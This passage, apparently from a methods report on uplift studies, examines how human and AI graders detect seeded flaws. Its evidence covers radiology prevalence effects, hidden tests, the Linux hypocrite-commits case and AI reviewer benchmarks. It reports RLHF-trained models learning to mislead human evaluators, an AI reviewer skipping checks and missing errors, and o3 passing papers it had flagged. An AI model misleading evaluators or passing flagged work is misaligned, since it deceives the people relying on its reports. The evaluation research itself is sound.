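Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on specialists at work. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an academic hospital. Fifty showed a cancer that a biopsy had confirmed, either then or at a later screening, and fifty came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. The insertions raised the share of cancers in the workload from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

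The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not significant. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible, since at least one of the six laboratory readers found each of them, and seven were found by all six.

The rates imply that the criterion fell, as expected, from 0.16 in the clinic to −0.28 in the laboratory, and that sensitivity rose from 1.37 to 1.79. If only the criterion had changed, a detection rate of 88% in the laboratory would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 42%, not 27%. With only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, the apparent rise in sensitivity could easily be chance. It could also mean that something besides rarity, such as reading without interruptions, helped the radiologists in the laboratory.

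Evans and colleagues could not separate the effect of rarity from the effect of setting, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with 1% prevalence would require thousands of healthy cases. Evans and colleagues argue that the setting is unlikely to explain the extra misses, since motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is plausible, but the 18-point difference in miss rates is the combined effect of rarity and setting.

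#### A laboratory study without the effect

In a 2003 laboratory study, David Gur's group varied the prevalence of abnormalities in chest images and found no effect on readers' performance. Fourteen readers rated their confidence that the images showed particular abnormalities, at five levels of prevalence between 2% and 28%. The study measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Gur, Bandos and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (2007).

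That area depends on how readers rank the images, not on where they set the threshold. If a reader becomes equally more cautious about every image, the ranking doesn't change, so neither does the area. The 2003 result is therefore compatible with a change in threshold, but it conflicts with the idea that rarity makes people worse at telling disease from health.

The reanalysis found a shift in the opposite direction from the one in the tool search. In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, when the prevalence of lung nodules fell from 21% to 2%, average ratings rose from 15.4 to 20.1 for images without nodules and from 52.6 to 57.6 for images with them. Readers had become more suspicious of both kinds of image, but the gap between the ratings barely changed.

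Readers' expectations may explain the disagreement better than the actual number of targets. Laboratory sets usually contain far more disease than a clinic sees, and readers know this. If few abnormal images appear, they may suspect that they are overlooking some. Feedback after each image would correct that impression. In the research that Caruso and colleagues review, searchers who were told after each response whether they were right became more cautious about reporting targets as targets grew rarer. Those without feedback shifted less or, in some classification tasks, became readier to report a target. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found that both experts and novices adjusted their criteria to prevalence only when they had feedback. Radiologists in a clinic get little immediate feedback, but they already know that cancer is rare.

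Graders in an uplift study rarely learn whether their verdicts were right, so their prior beliefs about the plans could matter a great deal. A rubric that requires a verdict on every gate makes it harder to give up early. Both are reasons to expect a smaller prevalence effect in graders than in people searching images, although neither rules the effect out.

Even if flaws are common overall, a particular kind may be rare. In a mobile game about airport security, players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A grader who fails a gate in nearly every plan may still overlook a kind of flaw that appears only once in hundreds of plans.

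### Behaviour in the laboratory and the clinic

Evidence from mammography suggests that experts do not always do better when they know about a test, so the result may not be an upper limit. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), also from Gur's group, compared nine experienced radiologists' decisions in the clinic with their decisions on the same mammograms in a later laboratory session. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic, and their performance there varied less from one radiologist to another.

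Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, gave each of ten expert readers a test set of about 200 mammograms that the reader had previously reported in an Australian screening programme. Agreement between the clinic and the test was between 0.69 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.77 for another group who read one set twice under identical conditions. Median scores were higher in the test than in the clinic, though the differences in detection rate were not significant.

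How Soh and colleagues chose the cases may explain the higher scores. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which set the clinical detection rate at about 50% in advance. Readers will probably catch some of the cancers they missed partly through bad luck when they see them again, even without taking extra care.

Readers may also lower their threshold when a false alarm will harm nobody. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five experienced readers could recall as many women as they liked in a laboratory test. They recalled between 18.5% and 34% of cases, against a clinical target of 10% for a first screening. The study lists several possible causes, including that the readers knew no patient would be affected, expected an unusual number of cancers, and lacked earlier images.

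These studies don't give experimenters a way to correct results from a test that graders know about. Knowing about the test may make graders more careful, less motivated or more suspicious, and the net effect probably depends on the task.

### An AI reviewer told the wrong error rate

Reviewers' beliefs about a document's author can also change how much they check. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two experiments in which 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest images, half of them abnormal. Those told that 9 were abnormal spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image, while those told that 22 were abnormal spent 17 to 18 seconds. The extra time apparently did not affect accuracy, according to a conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that summarizes earlier eye-tracking research on chest images.

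In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) found a much more damaging reaction in an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short drafts, each containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Each draft had either no error or one seeded wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes and saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

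Lijo seeded errors in 30% of 40 drafts and ran the same drafts with different instructions. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer checked enough to catch every wrong figure. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. All the misses came from not looking, since the reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error.

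Another set of instructions gave the 3% figure but told the reviewer to treat claims about track record as unverified. This hardly helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews the model called the figure unverified and then did no checks.

The reviewer was partly just following the arithmetic in its instructions, since 3% is below the break-even rate. Lijo tested one model and points out that the result isn't direct evidence about people. But it shows one way a seeded-error experiment can go wrong regardless of the graders' expertise. If the experimenters describe the test documents as rough drafts and the real plans as the work of a capable model, the experiment may overestimate how carefully graders will check the real plans.

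### The gorilla in the lung scan

People can also miss something large because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the final scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

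Untrained people did the same search as the radiologists, and *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* interprets the comparison as a sign that experience in a monitoring task may partly protect against inattentional blindness. Across 14 studies, Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Expertise seemed to make people more likely to miss the object in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), where professional analysts missed the large version of a gorilla hidden in a fingerprint more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen interpret this as skilled filtering of irrelevant detail rather than poor decision-making.

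The lung scan result is good evidence that experts can look at an obvious anomaly and not register it when they are searching for something else. It does not show that radiologists miss 83% of serious disease, because the anomaly was a gorilla, which nobody had asked about, and overlooking it would not have changed any patient's treatment. A missed tumour of that size would not be comparable, because radiologists know what tumours look like and expect to find some.

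A fatal flaw that no gate in the rubric mentions is the nearest equivalent to the gorilla in the inattentional blindness experiment. A grader may read the passage containing the flaw and miss it because she is thinking only about the gate she is scoring. When experimenters seed flaws outside the rubric, they should choose ones that could occur in a real plan, because an absurd insertion would measure inattentional blindness in general, which is less useful to a developer.

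### Tests hidden in ordinary work

Airports and some forensic laboratories insert tests into routine work to avoid a difference between test and routine conditions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the airport system, Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, the software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to some of them. If the screener reports the threat, a message immediately explains that it was fictitious. Supervisors track each screener's detection rate, and screeners who fall below the standard in a given month have to take more training.

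The hidden images may improve the performance they are meant to measure. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for the letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and their false-alarm rate stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained it.

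*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when researchers added fake targets to a simulated breast-screening task, participants found more targets, but their false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%.

If seeded errors affect graders in the same way, a batch full of seeded allocation flaws will make graders watch for allocation flaws, even in the real plans, but will do little to help them detect other flaws. The measured rate would then overstate how often graders detect the kinds of flaw that the experimenters didn't seed. Withholding feedback until the end might not prevent this, because Becker and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from making the target seem more common. Experimenters can reduce the problem by varying the kinds of flaw and keeping seeded documents a small share of the batch.

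Forensic laboratories face a harder problem, because their tests involve physical evidence. In an ordinary proficiency test, an analyst receives a labelled sample, knows it is a test, and can take unusual care. In a blind test, the laboratory's quality staff prepare a fictitious case, with evidence, packaging and paperwork like those the police would send, and submit it through the usual channels, so the analyst treats it as casework. This tests the analyst's skill and the rest of the process, including how staff record the evidence and who checks the conclusion.

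The Houston Forensic Science Center has run a blind testing programme since 2015, and its analysts know that some of their cases are fictitious. Blind testing is still unusual. In 2014, about one in ten publicly funded crime laboratories in the United States used it, according to the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics. Making a convincing fictitious case takes time, and the laboratory must keep the invented results out of police databases.

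Written plans are easier to fake than evidence. A seeded protocol only has to match the participants' protocols in format, length and style, and the experimenters can add it to the pile before the graders start.

### How much to tell the graders

Experimenters have to decide how much to tell graders about a test. With full disclosure, graders know that a particular session or set of documents is a test, so nobody is deceived and they can prepare or refuse. But the experiment then measures how graders perform when they know they are being tested, which the mammography studies suggest may be better or worse than their ordinary work.

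Giving graders no notice preserves their ordinary behaviour, but it uses their time and judgement without their agreement. Some of the *BMJ*'s reviewers took part in an experiment without being told. Editors can at least say that these reviewers had agreed to review papers for the journal.

The best-known failure of this approach came from software. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether volunteer reviewers would notice flaws in code submitted to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Using false names, they sent the kernel's maintainers several small patches that appeared to fix bugs but introduced vulnerabilities. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021), they said they had stepped in before anyone could merge the flawed code. The university's ethics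 board decided that the project was not human-subjects research.

In April 2021, a student from the same group submitted more patches of doubtful value. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment, banned the university from contributing, and began removing its earlier patches. Volunteers then had to recheck more than 400 of them, and most were sound. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper.

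Preventing the flawed code from reaching users was necessary, but it did not address the reviewers' objections. They had spent unpaid time on work submitted in bad faith, and afterwards they could not tell which of the university's contributions to trust. Nobody in charge of the project had agreed to the experiment on their behalf. The experiment also taught very little scientifically. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later found that developers had rejected or ignored all the patches that really were flawed, but there were only a handful, far too few to estimate a detection rate.

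General notice avoids most of these problems. Graders consent in advance to some documents being tests, without learning which ones, and the experimenters explain everything afterwards. Evans and colleagues did something close to this. All 14 radiologists gave written consent before the study began, but the inserted mammograms looked like any others. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one, the researchers revealed that the case was not real, and they kept every inserted case out of the official records.

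Graders who are told that a study includes hidden tests, but not which plans are tests, may read more carefully than usual. This doesn't bias the result if they grade the study's real plans in the same batch, because they will read those more carefully too. The detection rate then measures how well they detected flaws in that study, which is what the study's developer needs. It would not measure how well they detect flaws in later studies without hidden tests.

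The notice should not give the share of documents that have planted flaws. Telling graders it is 5% might change how hard they look, and giving a false number would deceive them, which general notice is meant to avoid. The notice should explain what happens to the scores, since a biologist who fears that a bad result will reach her employer may fail every doubtful gate to protect herself. Afterward, the experimenters can ask each grader to guess which documents were tests. If the guesses are much better than chance, and not simply because the graders found the planted flaws, the test was not hidden.

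## Whether polished writing hides flaws

Hidden seeds give a detection rate for a study as a whole, but an uplift study compares arms, and graders may catch the same kind of flaw more often in one arm than in another. This differential detection can distort the comparison more than a low detection rate that is the same in every arm.

Suppose the protocols in both arms average six fatal flaws each, so the AI system made no difference. If graders catch half of the flaws in each arm, they report three per protocol, and the study correctly finds no uplift. If they catch 60% of the flaws in the internet-only arm and 40% in the AI arm, they report 3.6 and 2.4, and the AI system appears to have prevented a third of the flaws. To correct this error, researchers need a separate detection rate for each arm.

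AI-assisted plans may read better, leading graders to trust them more and catch fewer of their flaws. The study would then overstate uplift, and the developer might restrict a model more than necessary. Graders might instead distrust text that sounds like AI and read it more harshly, causing the study to understate uplift. That mistake is more dangerous because it makes a harmful model look safe. The same study could include graders of both kinds.

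### The same errors in two versions of a paper

Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) showed that reviewers can miss more errors in one version of a paper than in another, even when the errors are identical. They invented a trial of antibiotics for people having joint replacements or spine surgery, in which all the patients had a dose before the operation and half continued treatment for 24 hours afterwards. One treatment worked better in one version of the paper, while neither clearly did in the other.

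The two versions differed only in their results. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, both contained the same five subtle errors in the same places. The researchers randomly assigned 238 reviewers from two orthopaedic journals to one of the versions, and 210 returned reviews. The reviewers knew that a test paper might arrive during the year and could opt out, but nobody told them which paper it was.

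| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected, out of five (mean) | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Score for the methods section (mean) | 8.24 | 7.53 |

All three differences were statistically significant. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), notes that reviewers gave the positive version a higher methods score even though the methods sections were identical. The detection rates, about 8% and 17%, are both low, but the twofold difference is the greater problem for anyone comparing the two papers.

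The effect on recommendations may depend on who the reviewers are. At one journal, 98% recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the no-difference version. At the second journal, the figures were 97% and 90%, and the difference was not significant. Reviewers who disliked the no-difference paper may have looked harder for reasons to reject it, or written down errors they would otherwise have left unmentioned. Either would matter in an uplift study, because its result depends on what graders report.

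This experiment is evidence about framing and only indirectly about fluency, because the two versions differed in their finding but were equally well written. It shows that a reader's reaction to a paper's message can affect how many errors she reports, but not that good writing produces the same reaction.

Even without results to report, an author can overstate how likely a plan is to work. Some experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic complained that its speculative predictions sounded as confident as established protocol steps. AI-assisted plans may therefore differ from other plans in how confidently they are framed, as well as in fluency.

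Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an older Scandinavian experiment in which his team gave reviewers the same paper either in English or in their own language. Those who read the English version rated it as stronger and missed more of the seeded errors. They may have been impressed by the English, or they may have found errors harder to notice in a second language. The second explanation could also account for the higher ratings, since a paper looks stronger to someone who has missed its errors.

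### Training a model on human approval

The best-known experiment on whether people detect errors in AI text is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), now mainly of historical interest because its models were small and old. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, build an automatic scorer that imitates those judgements, and train the model to score highly.

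The researchers compared models before and after such training on two tasks. In the first, 35 freelance evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators didn't know which model had produced each answer.

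Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% after training, or from 47% to 70% with a different automatic score. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on the others, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

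The reading task gives some support to the idea that polish hides flaws. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake obvious. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing.

The programming task suggests the opposite, because the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read. They had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on running a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the untrained model's wrong program was neatly divided into parts, which made the error easy for evaluators to find.

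Wen and colleagues also didn't hold the flaws constant. They compared the two models' wrong answers to the same questions, but the models could be wrong in different ways. Training may have changed how the models presented their mistakes, which mistakes they made, or both.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with specialist evaluators or with recent models. The closest work is a pair of studies on research proposals. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 natural language processing researchers reviewed proposals without knowing whether an expert or an AI system had written them. The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Reviewers rated its ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas.

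In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human proposals and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work, and other experts then reviewed the results blind. The mean effectiveness score, on a ten-point scale, fell only slightly for the human proposals, from 4.83 before the work to 4.78 after it. For the AI proposals, it fell from 6.00 to 4.13.

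Experts had therefore overrated the AI proposals on paper, which could happen if they had missed more of the weaknesses in those proposals. But the researchers had put every proposal into the same writing style before the first review, so polished prose probably isn't the reason. The comparison has other limits. A forecast of effectiveness can be wrong even if the plan has no flaw a reader could have found. People also spent less time on the AI proposals, an average of 94 hours against 113, although reviewers rated the code equally good.

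### Recognizing and disliking AI text

Graders can deliberately treat AI-assisted plans more harshly only if they can identify them, and most people can't. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, summarizes six experiments in which 4,600 participants were right 50% to 52% of the time about whether text was AI-generated. But it also cites research in which people who use language models daily for writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy.

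Professional expertise helps only a little in recognizing AI text. In one study covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Specialists who grade uplift studies may well use chatbots every day, so some could guess, without being told, which study arm a response came from by its prose.

Readers can also dislike AI prose that isn't labeled as AI. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked judges to compare passages in which trained writers and AI models imitated well-known authors. Expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons when the models worked from prompts. After the models were trained further on those authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62%. Lay judges preferred the AI writing in both cases.

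These results make the distrust hypothesis plausible but don't test it. The judges chose between pieces of creative writing, and a biologist who finds a protocol's style irritating may not check its steps any more carefully. The reversal after further training also suggests that any effect of style could change from one model to the next, so a developer couldn't safely reuse an estimate from an earlier model.

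### Errors outside a grader's field

Graders might miss more flaws in AI-assisted plans regardless of style, because these plans may contain more errors outside the graders' own fields. One of Anthropic's red-teamers warned that people using the model may not recognize errors outside their field, and graders have the same difficulty.

Someone writing a clinical trial protocol with only the internet may know little statistics and leave the analysis section nearly empty, which any grader can see. A chatbot can fill the section with a plausible analysis whose flaw only a statistician would notice. This could realistically happen with Mythos Preview, because the red-teamers praised its ability to combine research from several disciplines in a single session.

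The effect could be large. Suppose a cardiologist catches 80% of the flaws in her own field and 30% of those outside it. If 80% of the flaws in the internet-only arm are in her field, she catches 70% overall. If only half of the flaws in the AI arm are in her field, she catches 55%. She catches each kind of flaw equally often in both arms, so this isn't strictly differential detection, but it distorts the comparison in the same way. An observer might blame the writing because she missed a larger share of the flaws in the better-written plans.

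Graders may miss a flaw because polished writing hides it or because it lies outside their expertise. If a cardiologist misses a statistical flaw for lack of expertise, adding a statistician to the panel would help, but rewriting the plan would not. To separate the two causes, experimenters can record which field each seeded flaw belongs to and compare detection rates within each field.

### Placing the same flaw in plain and polished documents

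A direct test would use a plain and a polished version of the same document, each with and without the same flaw. The table uses invented wording to show how one passage of the blood-pressure protocol might look.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Stats person makes list on computer, list stays at centre. Patient consents, clinic phones, centre registers patient then says which drug. | A statistician generates the allocation list by computer and keeps it at the coordinating centre. Once a patient has consented, the clinic telephones the centre, which registers the patient before naming the drug. |
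| Flawed | Stats person makes list on computer, each clinic gets its part. Patient consents, nurse gives next drug on list, then registers patient. | A statistician generates the allocation list by computer and sends each clinic its section. Once a patient has consented, the nurse gives the next drug on the list and then registers the patient. |

The polished version has better grammar and smoother sentences, but it adds no facts or reassurances. If it called the allocation "rigorous", the experiment would test the effect of a false claim as well as style. The two versions should also be similar in length, since a flaw may be harder to find in a longer text. Experts who know about the flaw then check that it is equally fatal in both versions.

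The experimenters randomly assign graders to versions, and no grader sees two versions of the same protocol. The main result is the detection rate in plain documents minus the detection rate in polished ones. A positive difference means polish hides flaws, and a negative difference means it exposes them or makes graders suspicious.

The sound versions help explain the result. Suppose graders catch 70% of the flaws in plain documents and wrongly object to 20% of the sound passages. Their sensitivity, *d*′, is then 1.37. The table shows three possible results for the polished documents.

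| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 1.41 | Graders trust polished text more |
| 55% | 20% | 0.97 | Polish makes flaws harder to distinguish from sound work |
| 80% | 30% | 1.37 | Graders are more suspicious of polished text |

In the first and third rows, the graders' ability to see the flaw has barely changed, but their willingness to object has. Clearer instructions about what deserves a fail might correct the change in willingness, but would probably help less in the second row, where graders have more trouble seeing the flaw.

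To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 55%, the experiment needs about 160 verdicts on flawed documents in each style. Twenty graders could provide them by reading 32 short protocols each, eight in each of the four versions. This calculation treats all verdicts as independent, but some flaws are harder than others for everyone. The experimenters should therefore use many different flaws and account for differences in difficulty in the analysis.

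A third version would help separate the effect of polish from that of AI style. A human editor could write one polished version and an AI model another, with the same facts in both. If graders do worse only on the AI version, fluency alone can't be the cause. Experimenters can then ask graders which documents they thought an AI had written, and check whether they raised more objections to those.

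Even if an experiment clearly showed that graders catch the same flaw equally often in plain and polished documents, detection rates could still differ between the arms of a real uplift study. AI models may produce flaws that are harder to catch in any style, as the programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggest. Experimenters could investigate this by collecting natural flaws from both arms of an earlier, harmless study and writing each one into both a plain and a polished document. They could then compare the effect of a flaw's origin with the effect of writing style.

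### Rewriting every submission in one style

If style affects graders, experimenters can remove the differences in style before grading. In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues first gave human writers and the AI system the same template, with sections such as the problem, the method and a step-by-step plan. They then used a language model to rewrite every proposal in one style without changing its content. Replacing the human graders with AI reviewers wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since presentation can mislead them too.

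In a small check, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. One of the researchers also read every human proposal to make sure the rewriting had preserved its content. This sensible precaution is harder to apply to a plan in which one misplaced word can make the procedure fail.

A rewriting model may repair a flaw while tidying the prose. Suppose a participant writes "nurse gets next drug from centre's list", meaning that the nurse has a copy of the list. The model might turn this into an instruction to telephone the centre for the next assignment, which would remove the trial's fatal flaw. A model may also add a flaw. If it wrote out all the steps of the DNA protocol that told readers to "repeat the extraction", it would have to specify where to restart. Specifying the wrong step would introduce an error that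 the participant might not have made.

These changes could introduce a new bias between the arms. Rough plans need more rewriting than polished ones, so the model has more chances to fix or introduce flaws. If it mostly fixes flaws, the internet-only plans will improve more, and the study will understate uplift. Rewriting can also remove useful warnings, such as a participant's note that she isn't sure about a dose.

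If polish hides flaws, rewriting every plan as fluent prose may equalize the detection rates by lowering the rate for the plain plans, so rewriting them as bare lists of numbered steps would be better. Giving participants in every arm the same form to fill in is safer still, because it removes some of the differences without anyone altering what they wrote.

Experimenters who rewrite submissions can test the process with seeded errors before using it. They put known flaws in rough and polished plans, run the plans through the rewriting model, and have specialists check which flaws remain. They also run sound plans through the model to see whether it adds flaws. If 39 of 40 flaws remain in the polished plans but only 30 of 40 in the rough ones, the rewriting would bias the comparison it was meant to make fair.

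For the real submissions, a specialist who doesn't know which arm a plan is in can compare each rewritten plan with its original, step by step. She needs to know the subject well enough to notice flaws in the original, because otherwise a rewrite that silently fixes one looks like good editing.

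## How AI graders and written rubrics do on planted errors

A developer with too few specialists could have an AI model grade the plans, alone or alongside a person. Seeded errors can test an AI grader just as they test a human, and more cheaply, because the software can read hundreds of documents without remembering the clean versions. Some of these experiments are also useful to developers who use only human graders, because they test whether the rubric has gaps like those in the Beam trial.

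### How many errors AI reviewers catch

Litvak ran eleven AI systems on his ten altered psychology papers. The best, GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning setting, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from combining models that missed different errors.

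The systems that caught more errors generally wrote more comments. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 errors. With reasoning turned off, it wrote 704 and caught 66. No one checked how many of the remaining comments were correct. A specialist who must check fifty comments on every protocol may save little time by using an AI reader.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers to test twelve AI reviewers. They also included clean copies in the test. The table gives average detection rates for the ten systems (nine for machine learning) that caught more than a handful of errors.

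| Type of error | Astrophysics, subtle | Astrophysics, blatant | Machine learning, subtle | Machine learning, blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 72% | 57% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 59% | 55% | 64% |
| General | 54% | 69% | 71% | 81% |

The strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. But the subtle general errors were mostly typos and similar slips, and the reviewers caught more of those than of the "clear" general errors, such as a mismatch between a paper's methods and its results. In the machine-learning papers, they caught 71% of the subtle general errors and 45% of the clear ones. An AI grader with a good average detection rate might therefore catch typos in a protocol but miss a contradiction in its design.

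Citation errors were the hardest to catch, probably because a reviewer often has to open the cited paper to see them. Zubeldia and colleagues built a system called Skepthical that always downloads cited papers and checks claims against them. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code, an AI agent that could also download papers, never did so. Skepthical did not have this advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the other models had already been trained on that literature. Skepthical usually missed a citation error because it had not selected the claim for checking, and Lijo's AI reviewer also missed errors because it had not checked.

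For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints about clean copies were clearly wrong. This is the share of complaints that are mistaken, not a false-alarm rate, so it can't be used to calculate *d*′. Complaints about mathematics were wrong much more often. Among the stronger systems, 30% were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Unlike Greenhalgh, the AI reviewers showed no sign of stopping after finding one serious error. Each altered copy contained four errors, and the reviewers caught a given error 47% of the time when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. Testing whether the presence of other errors affects detection at all would require copies with a single error.

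Unlike the two experiments above, Xi and colleagues concentrated on fatal flaws. They planted 713 errors in machine-learning papers, each of which invalidates a claim in its paper. The best of five models from 2025, GPT-5, located 39% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper, and 19% when it could name three. These rates apply only to hard flaws, because the researchers had discarded errors that the model planting them judged too easy or could find itself. At the last stage of filtering, GPT-5 found about 53% of the errors it had planted, and the researchers removed those. GPT-5 would probably have scored higher without the filter.

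All these figures will date quickly. Litvak and Zubeldia and colleagues used models from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. A developer considering an AI grader has to test the model it will use.

### What the instructions change

The same model can do much better or worse depending on its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code three prompts for the astrophysics papers.

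| Prompt | Errors detected | Complaints about clean copies that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence asking for a referee's report | 29% | 7% |
| 471 words naming the kinds of error to look for | 53% | 17% |
| About 6,000 words of detailed instructions | 61% | 4% |

With the shortest prompt, the agent read the papers and replied. With the longest, it had the same tools but also wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers' calculations. The 471-word prompt produced most of the increase in detection but also more than doubled the share of wrong complaints.

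The longer prompts covered the kinds of error the researchers had planted, so the gain would probably be smaller for other kinds. A rubric has the same problem if its gates cover every seeded flaw but only some of the natural ones.

A much shorter instruction also helped in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), an audit of two older open-weight models. The models caught 12.1% of 145 errors planted in machine-learning manuscripts when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to check claims against the paper's results, tables and figures. Alharbi reports no false-alarm rate, so some of the increase may have come from the models flagging more problems overall, whether real or not.

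### Noticing a problem and still passing the paper

An AI reviewer can report a serious problem and then give the paper a good score. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had an AI model write papers about experiments that nobody had run, then gave them to three reviewing models. They set the pass mark so that the reviewers would accept about 32% of real submissions, similar to the rate at a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the papers presented their invented results.

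One of the reviewers, OpenAI's o3, questioned the integrity of between a quarter and half of the papers in each set, yet it gave an acceptable score to between 26% and 52% of those papers. The other two models sometimes had higher rates of this contradiction, but they questioned too few papers for those rates to mean much. These models are from 2025, and the experiment used wholly fabricated papers instead of sound papers with one seeded flaw. Still, the results show why experimenters should score an AI grader's verdict on each gate separately from its comments, as they would for a human grader.

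Jiang and colleagues then required the reviewers to check each paper for fabrication as part of the review. In a set of 100 papers, half of them real, the share that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the additional papers accepted may have been real ones that deserved it, but the reviewers' scores did not become stricter as they raised concerns about more papers.

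Jiang and colleagues recommend that a paper with an integrity flag should not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. A similar rule for a gated rubric would fail any gate on which the AI grader reports a fatal problem, unless a specialist disagrees. The rule is only as good as the grader's ability to tell flawed work from sound work, and o3's ability was limited:

| o3's task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | *d*′ |
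|---|---|---|---|
| Review the paper and check for fabrication | 82% | 45% | 1.03 |
| Check for fabrication only | 98% | 84% | 1.06 |

In the second task, o3 flagged nearly every fabrication because it flagged more papers overall, including real ones. Its sensitivity (*d*′), which measures how well it distinguished fabricated papers from real ones, barely changed. With either task, automatically failing every flagged paper would have rejected a large share of the real papers.

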